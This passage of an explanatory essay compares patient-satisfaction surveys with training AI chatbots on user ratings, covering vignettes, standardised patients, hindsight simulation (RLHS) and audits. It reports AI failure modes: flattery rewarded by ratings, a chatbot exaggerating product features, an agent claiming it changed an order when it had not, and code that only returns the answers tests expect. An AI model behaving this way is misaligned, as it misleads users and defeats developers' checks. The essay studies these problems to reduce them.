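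Correcting a false belief needs much less justification. A person who asks whether her relatives are spying on her wants to know the truth, and an honest answer leaves her free to decide what to do. The same applies to the patient with the painful calf, who may prefer reassurance but asked because she wanted to know whether she was in danger.

Preventing harm to other people can also justify an answer that the user dislikes. A friend to whom the user owes an apology, for example, doesn't get to rate the answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that protecting someone in immediate danger can matter more than preserving their independence.

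Likely regret is a weaker reason to refuse. Some people do regret letting Claude write their messages, but a developer cannot tell from the request alone who will. If Claude refused everyone who asked for a draft, it would also turn away people who struggle to write and would be glad of the help. Claude would interfere much less by asking users whether the draft sounds like them.

Users' willingness to defer to a model is also a poor defence of flattery. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called a flattering model "objective" had agreed to take advice and thought they were getting an independent opinion, but the model was mostly repeating their own view. Someone who says she wants only sympathy is asking for something different, and a developer would need another reason to refuse it.

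## Better ways to measure interactions and to train on user feedback

A patient may not notice that her doctor left something out. Or she may notice but forgive it, keep quiet about it, or never return the survey. A hospital that wants better evidence than satisfaction ratings has to decide which of these problems to solve, because a remedy for one often doesn't solve the others. AI developers who train on user feedback face the same choice.

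England's Friends and Family Test solves almost none of these problems. *Making the NHS Friends and Family Test 'fit for the future'* (Potter, King and Graham, 2025) reports that the average share of hospital inpatients who answer positively has stayed within 1.4 percentage points of 95.4% since 2014. The share barely changed even when NHS England changed the question in 2020. The quality of care may have been just as stable, but such a stable figure gives managers little to act on.

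*A Systematic Review of the Literature on the Validity, Reliability, and Utility* (King, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies of the test. Twelve provided evidence on its validity and mostly found limited associations between its scores and other indicators of quality. Only two addressed reliability. Studies of its usefulness found that praise motivated staff but the results did little to help them improve care.

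Potter and colleagues estimate that 205 English trusts, which run hospital, community and mental health services, together spend £10 million to £16 million a year collecting answers to the test, not counting staff time. They recommend reforming the test but keeping it compulsory. They work for Picker, a charity that helps hospitals run the test, and one of them also worked on the review.

### Asking what happened

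Experience reports mainly correct for low expectations and forgiveness, since a patient who excuses an overworked nurse can still report that the nurse never came. In the Malawian exit survey, such reports revealed omissions that the satisfaction ratings had hidden. Collecting them requires a longer form, because each event needs its own question. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, a review of survey methods, calls overall questions crude because they hide differences between aspects of care, but warns that long questionnaires burden patients.

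Patients can report an omission only if they know what should have happened. *Comparison of patient exit interviews with unannounced standardised patients* describes an attempt to teach them this at 16 HIV clinics in Lusaka, Zambia. Before their appointments, 1,111 patients received brief training that explained each aspect of care in the exit survey. Another 2,415 patients answered the survey without training, and staff did not know which patients had been trained. The trained patients were more likely to report a negative experience.

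The researchers had expected this because they thought politeness distorted ordinary exit interviews, but the training may also have helped patients notice more. Only patients willing to be trained received it, and they may have been more critical to begin with.

Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements in a questionnaire corrects for a narrower problem, the habit of agreeing with every statement. *Relationships between structure, process and outcome to assess quality* describes a South African patient questionnaire that included six negatively worded items for this reason. If a patient strongly agrees both that the nurse explained the medicine and that she did not, the patient scores 5 out of 5 on the first item and 1 on the second, which is scored in reverse. Her average is 3, so she no longer counts as satisfied, and the contradiction shows that her answers are unreliable. The extra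 items lengthen the form, and some people misread negative statements. The benefit is also limited, since reversing the statements in Nigeria lowered reported satisfaction by only eight percentage points.

### Open questions

Closed survey questions cover only subjects that the designers chose in advance, so the answers can miss what mattered most to a patient. Staff at a 944-bed American teaching hospital instead telephoned patients one to five days after they went home and asked them to name one thing that would have made their stay better. *What can we learn from patient dissatisfaction?* (2010) analyses 976 of these interviews, chosen at random from a year's calls.

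In 439 of them (45.0%), the patient or a representative suggested at least one improvement. They made 579 suggestions, including 154 about waiting, 152 about surroundings such as noisy roommates, 72 about communication, and 75 about safety, cleanliness or staff competence. One patient was about to go home when a doctor told him he was to have another procedure, then checked and found that he had the wrong man. A relative stopped a trainee nurse who was about to give an injection while holding another patient's chart. The hospital could not have learned about either mistake from a rating between 0 and 10.

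Most people who described disrespect mentioned a single encounter. A patient who meets 30 members of staff may reasonably give the hospital a high rating even if one of them mocked her weight, but the hospital still needs to know about the incident.

The 45% includes people who wanted better food or a television on the ceiling, so it does not measure how many patients received poor care. The wording also encouraged criticism by assuming that something could have been better, though 55% of patients suggested nothing. The study did not compare the suggestions with the same patients' ratings, so it cannot show how many satisfied patients had complaints. Callers reached only about half of the people they tried, and some patients may have held back because the callers worked for the hospital.

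Someone also has to read the answers, and in this study researchers sorted the suggestions into 42 categories. NIHR (2020), the English health service's research funder, reports that the service puts a lot of effort into collecting feedback but less into analysing it. Potter and colleagues suggest using AI to help with the analysis, but point out that doing it faster won't give staff time to act on the results.

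### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can use anchoring vignettes to measure people's expectations and how they use the rating scale. Each vignette is a short description of someone else's visit, which respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Researchers then replace each person's rating of their own visit with its position relative to that person's ratings of the vignettes.

Grace and Martin, the invented patients with different expectations, illustrate the calculation. Both rate how promptly a doctor saw them, from "very bad" to "very good". They also rate two vignettes, one about a three-hour wait and one about a 30-minute wait.

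| | Grace | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wait | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Rating of own wait | Good | Moderate |
| Rating of the three-hour vignette | Moderate | Very bad |
| Rating of the 30-minute vignette | Very good | Moderate |
| Rescaled position | 3 | 4 |

The rescaled rating is 1 if people rate their own wait below the three-hour vignette, 2 if they rate it the same, 3 if they rate it between the two vignettes, 4 if they rate it the same as the 30-minute vignette and 5 if they rate it higher. Rescaling puts Martin's clinic ahead of Grace's, whereas the original ratings put hers ahead although she waited four times as long as Martin.

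*Non-technical health care quality and health system responsiveness in middle-income countries* applies a simpler version in China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. Respondents rated one vignette for each of seven aspects of care. The researchers counted an aspect of a respondent's own visit as bad if the respondent rated it below the vignette for that aspect.

The method assumes that people judge their own visit by the same standard they apply to the vignettes. If Grace depends on her clinic and generously calls her own wait "very good", but judges the strangers' waits as before, her position rises to 4 and she ties with Martin. Vignettes can therefore correct for low expectations and habits in using the scale, but not for gratitude, fear or the allowances people make for their own nurse.

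The method also assumes that everyone understands a vignette in the same way. If a vignette describes a three-hour wait, one person may picture an emergency department and another a routine appointment. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, report that these assumptions often fail, and that vignettes are complex and lengthen surveys. They tested replacing some of the text with pictures. A hospital that only wants to compare groups of patients could save time by showing the vignettes to a sample of each group.

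### Actors and observers

These changes to a questionnaire would not help a patient judge whether she was given the right tablet, but a standardised patient can help assess this. *Quality of care* describes a standardised patient as a trained actor who visits a clinic unannounced, presents the symptoms of a set case and afterwards completes a checklist of what the provider did.

An actor playing the woman with the headaches could mention her sister's brain tumour only if the doctor asked about her family or her worries. The checklist would record whether he asked, whether he measured her blood pressure and whether he explained the side effects. The actor would have no reason to be grateful to the doctor or afraid of him. Every doctor would see the same case, so a doctor could not score badly just because his patients were sicker or harder to please.

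*Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study of rural clinics in south-western China, calls the use of standardised patients the gold standard for measuring what doctors actually do. The researchers trained five women for about two weeks to present the same case of suspected asthma and to refuse invasive procedures safely. In Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014), *Unannounced standardized patients*, the standardised patients assessed not only the doctor but also the medical assistants and how easy it was to find one's way around the clinic.

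Sending actors as unannounced standardised patients is expensive, and each fake appointment takes a real one away from someone. An actor can't fake an infected wound or a ten-year relationship with a doctor. A single visit may also catch a good doctor on a bad day, so judging one doctor fairly would take several visits. Doctors may object to being deceived, though many accept it when they know the scheme exists. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (2020), Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues used standardised patients to give feedback to practices in New Jersey, and 59 of 64 providers volunteered.

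Observers can instead watch real consultations, including those of patients too confused to answer a questionnaire. But observation takes a lot of time (240 hours for the six wards that Gould and colleagues studied), and staff may behave better when watched. Observers also disagree, as the doctors who scored Burt and colleagues' films did, so a reliable judgement may need several of them. A hospital can therefore observe only a sample of interactions. It should choose some of that sample at random, because observing only staff who receive complaints would miss problems among staff with high ratings.

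### Outcome checks for AI systems

AI developers can often check results much more easily. They can run the code a chatbot wrote, compare its answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or look up whether an agent changed a booking. If they reward the model for the result, it gets no reward for telling a customer that it has changed a T-shirt order when it has not. In GAUGE, an AI judge that could see the agent's actions was much better than the human raters at recognising failures, although it missed some.

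A check covers only what its designer thought of. In PersonaCUABench, the checking program counted it as a failure when an agent showed the user a draft before sending it, even though the user had asked to see the draft first. A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the job, for example by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Many requests, including most requests for marriage advice, have no result that a program can verify. Even when a program can verify the result, users' ratings remain useful for judging whether an explanation was clear or a manner was rude.

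### Ratings after the consequences

Another remedy is to ask users for ratings after they know how things turned out. If a user rates a chatbot right after a conversation about which television to buy, the rating depends partly on how good the user expects the television to be. The chatbot can influence that expectation by exaggerating, so training on these ratings can reward exaggeration.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some of them could harm people. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with AI models playing the users. In the shopping task, it works as follows:

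1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, which is a language model used to predict what happens next, simulates the outcome. For example, the customer discovers that the television does not have 8K resolution.
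4. An AI evaluator that knows the outcomes compares two such interactions and chooses the better service.
5. The researchers use thousands of these choices to train the chatbot.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made before the outcome was known. They scored each customer's decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,750 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,400 scored 0.8.

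Training a small Llama 2 model on immediate feedback produced satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average decision score of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. Training with hindsight raised the average decision score to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on a Llama 3 model. Each participant received a product requirement, talked to one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

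| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Even these early ratings correlated with the quality of people's decisions for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation for the other. An honest chatbot gives users the information they need to judge it, which may explain the difference.

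The simulation does not have to be perfectly accurate. When the small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes in place of a much larger one, the average decision score still reached 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by misleading her. But mistakes in one direction would do harm. For example, if the world model seldom predicted blood clots in patients with painful calves, the training would favour telling these patients not to worry.

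How far ahead the simulation looks also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that leaving out everything after N steps can distort a comparison between two ways of advising someone by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the reward at each step can vary by one point, the limit is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A shopping task needs only a few steps, but the effects of advice to leave a job could take years to appear. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for such cases.

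The shopping experiment was also unusually favourable to the method, because a single fact, the missing feature, settled whether a purchase was suitable. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could keep its high rating. The same could happen with a doctor who wrongly talked a patient out of an operation.

Real delayed ratings have other drawbacks. Fewer people reply, and good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance. Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for missing replies or for people who still believe something false that the chatbot told them.

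### Signals from the course of a conversation

Very few users rate anything, so developers also look for signs of satisfaction in the conversation itself. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, using about 2,100 conversations whose users had rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then measured how often the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal, and how long the pauses were.

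A model trained only on these measurements correctly predicted which of two conversations had the higher rating 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read the full transcript was right 70.0% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2%. The comparison may favor the measurements, because the researchers trained the first model on users' ratings but only gave the language model instructions.

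The measurements are easy to collect and can cover users who never give a rating. Users were less satisfied when the assistant kept repeating itself, which a developer would want to know even if nobody complained. However, the method predicts satisfaction, so it misses the same problems as satisfaction ratings. The conversation about the T-shirts went smoothly and would probably have scored well. Gooding and Grefenstette did not train a chatbot on their signal. A chatbot trained on it might learn to sound less repetitive without becoming more helpful.

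### Limiting and auditing user approval

A developer can also give user approval less weight in training, as Meta did by combining hearts with helpfulness and safety scores. But a low weight protects users only from errors that some other part of the reward can detect. Suppose correctness makes up 90% of the reward and approval 10%, each scored from 0 to 1. A correct but unwelcome answer that scores 1 for correctness and 0.3 for approval totals 0.93, while a wrong but pleasing answer that scores 0 and 0.9 totals 0.09. If the correctness check misses the mistake, however, the wrong answer scores 1 for correctness and its total rises to 0.99, which is higher than the correct answer's.

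More training can also undo the protection of giving user feedback a low weight. In Shapira and colleagues' muscle example, a one-point advantage for agreeing with the user raised agreement from 20% to 65% at a training strength of 2. Reducing that advantage to 0.1 points doesn't help if the developer trains at a strength of 20, because the product of the two is the same. A low weight also means the chatbot learns less from users about warmth, clarity and other things they are well placed to judge.

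Since no fixed weight is safe, developers need to compare high-scoring answers regularly with experts' judgements or real outcomes. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend testing an AI judge against verifiable results on a representative set of tasks to find out which comparisons it gets right. A company can then use the judge for those comparisons and repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the judge. The researchers also tried to correct the judge's scores using data from other agents and conversations, but the corrections did not work on new ones, so a company can't keep applying the correction from a single audit.

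Audits should include the answers that the reward model scores highest, because training makes answers like those more common. They also need enough cases to detect small changes. If experts find mistakes in 20 of 100 high-scoring answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, so the audit could easily miss a small deterioration since the last one. Mistakes confined to a small group of users would be even harder to find, unless the auditors sampled that group separately.

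### Investigating low ratings without rewarding high ones

In Burt and colleagues' films, low patient scores were a better sign of poor communication than high scores were of good communication. This suggests investigating low ratings but not rewarding high ones without other evidence. A participant in a discussion held by Potter and colleagues similarly compared the Friends and Family Test to a smoke detector, which can signal a problem without identifying its cause.

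Investigating only low ratings misses people who are dissatisfied but silent, and those who do not know that anything went wrong. For example, suppose a clinic has 1,000 consultations, of which 100 are poor. Patients give low ratings to 20 of the poor ones and 27 of the 900 good ones. If the clinic investigates all 47, it finds that 43% were poor, compared with about 10% if it had picked consultations at random. But 80 poor consultations remain among the other 953. If the clinic also checked 50 of those 953 at random, it would find about four poor ones, enough to show that many more exist.

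In some settings, low ratings don't help investigators find failures. In GAUGE, the conversations that left the human raters dissatisfied had failed no more often than the rest, so an investigator who started with them would have found no more failures than one who chose at random. Starting with low-rated conversations works only where people can tell that something has gone wrong.

Low ratings can also be unfair, since a patient may be angry about the parking or prejudiced against the doctor. People at the same discussion reported that some complainants use the Friends and Family Test vexatiously, which is easy because it is anonymous and anyone can respond repeatedly. In the invented clinic, a doctor who handled 1,000 consultations well would still receive about 30 low ratings. An investigation should therefore first check whether the doctor has more low ratings than expected for her mix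 of patients, and nobody should cut her pay before it ends. Repeated investigations would still burden doctors, especially those whose patients rate strictly.

The hardest cases for the rule are correct refusals. In Martinez and colleagues' telemedicine study, 28% of patients who received no prescription gave fewer than five stars, compared with 10% of those who received an antibiotic. If the service reviewed every consultation with fewer than five stars, a doctor would be reviewed nearly three times as often when she prescribed nothing as when she prescribed an antibiotic. A fair reviewer would clear her each time, but she might start prescribing antibiotics to avoid the reviews.

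Reviewing a random 20% of the remaining consultations as well would raise the rates to about 42% and 28%, so refusing would lead to only one and a half times as many reviews. The service could remove the difference by choosing all its reviews of respiratory infections at random. It would then also find unnecessary prescriptions that patients had rated five stars.

An AI developer can easily lose the asymmetry in training. If the developer subtracts points for a thumbs-down and adds none for a thumbs-up, the model still learns to prefer answers that avoid a thumbs-down, including flattery and unsafe help. To keep the asymmetry, the developer has to treat a thumbs-down as a reason to inspect the answer, then reward or penalise the model based on what the inspection finds, so that a correct refusal earns a reward even if it annoyed the user.

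Inspection takes a lot of work. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 114,000 of the rated interactions with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied. A developer could reduce the work by inspecting only a sample, or by using an AI judge that it checks against experts' judgments.

Withholding rewards for high ratings also has a drawback, because some of those ratings are deserved. A patient's rating of "very good" is reasonable evidence that she felt well treated, and a hospital that values kindness can praise its staff on that basis, but it needs other evidence before paying them for good medical care.
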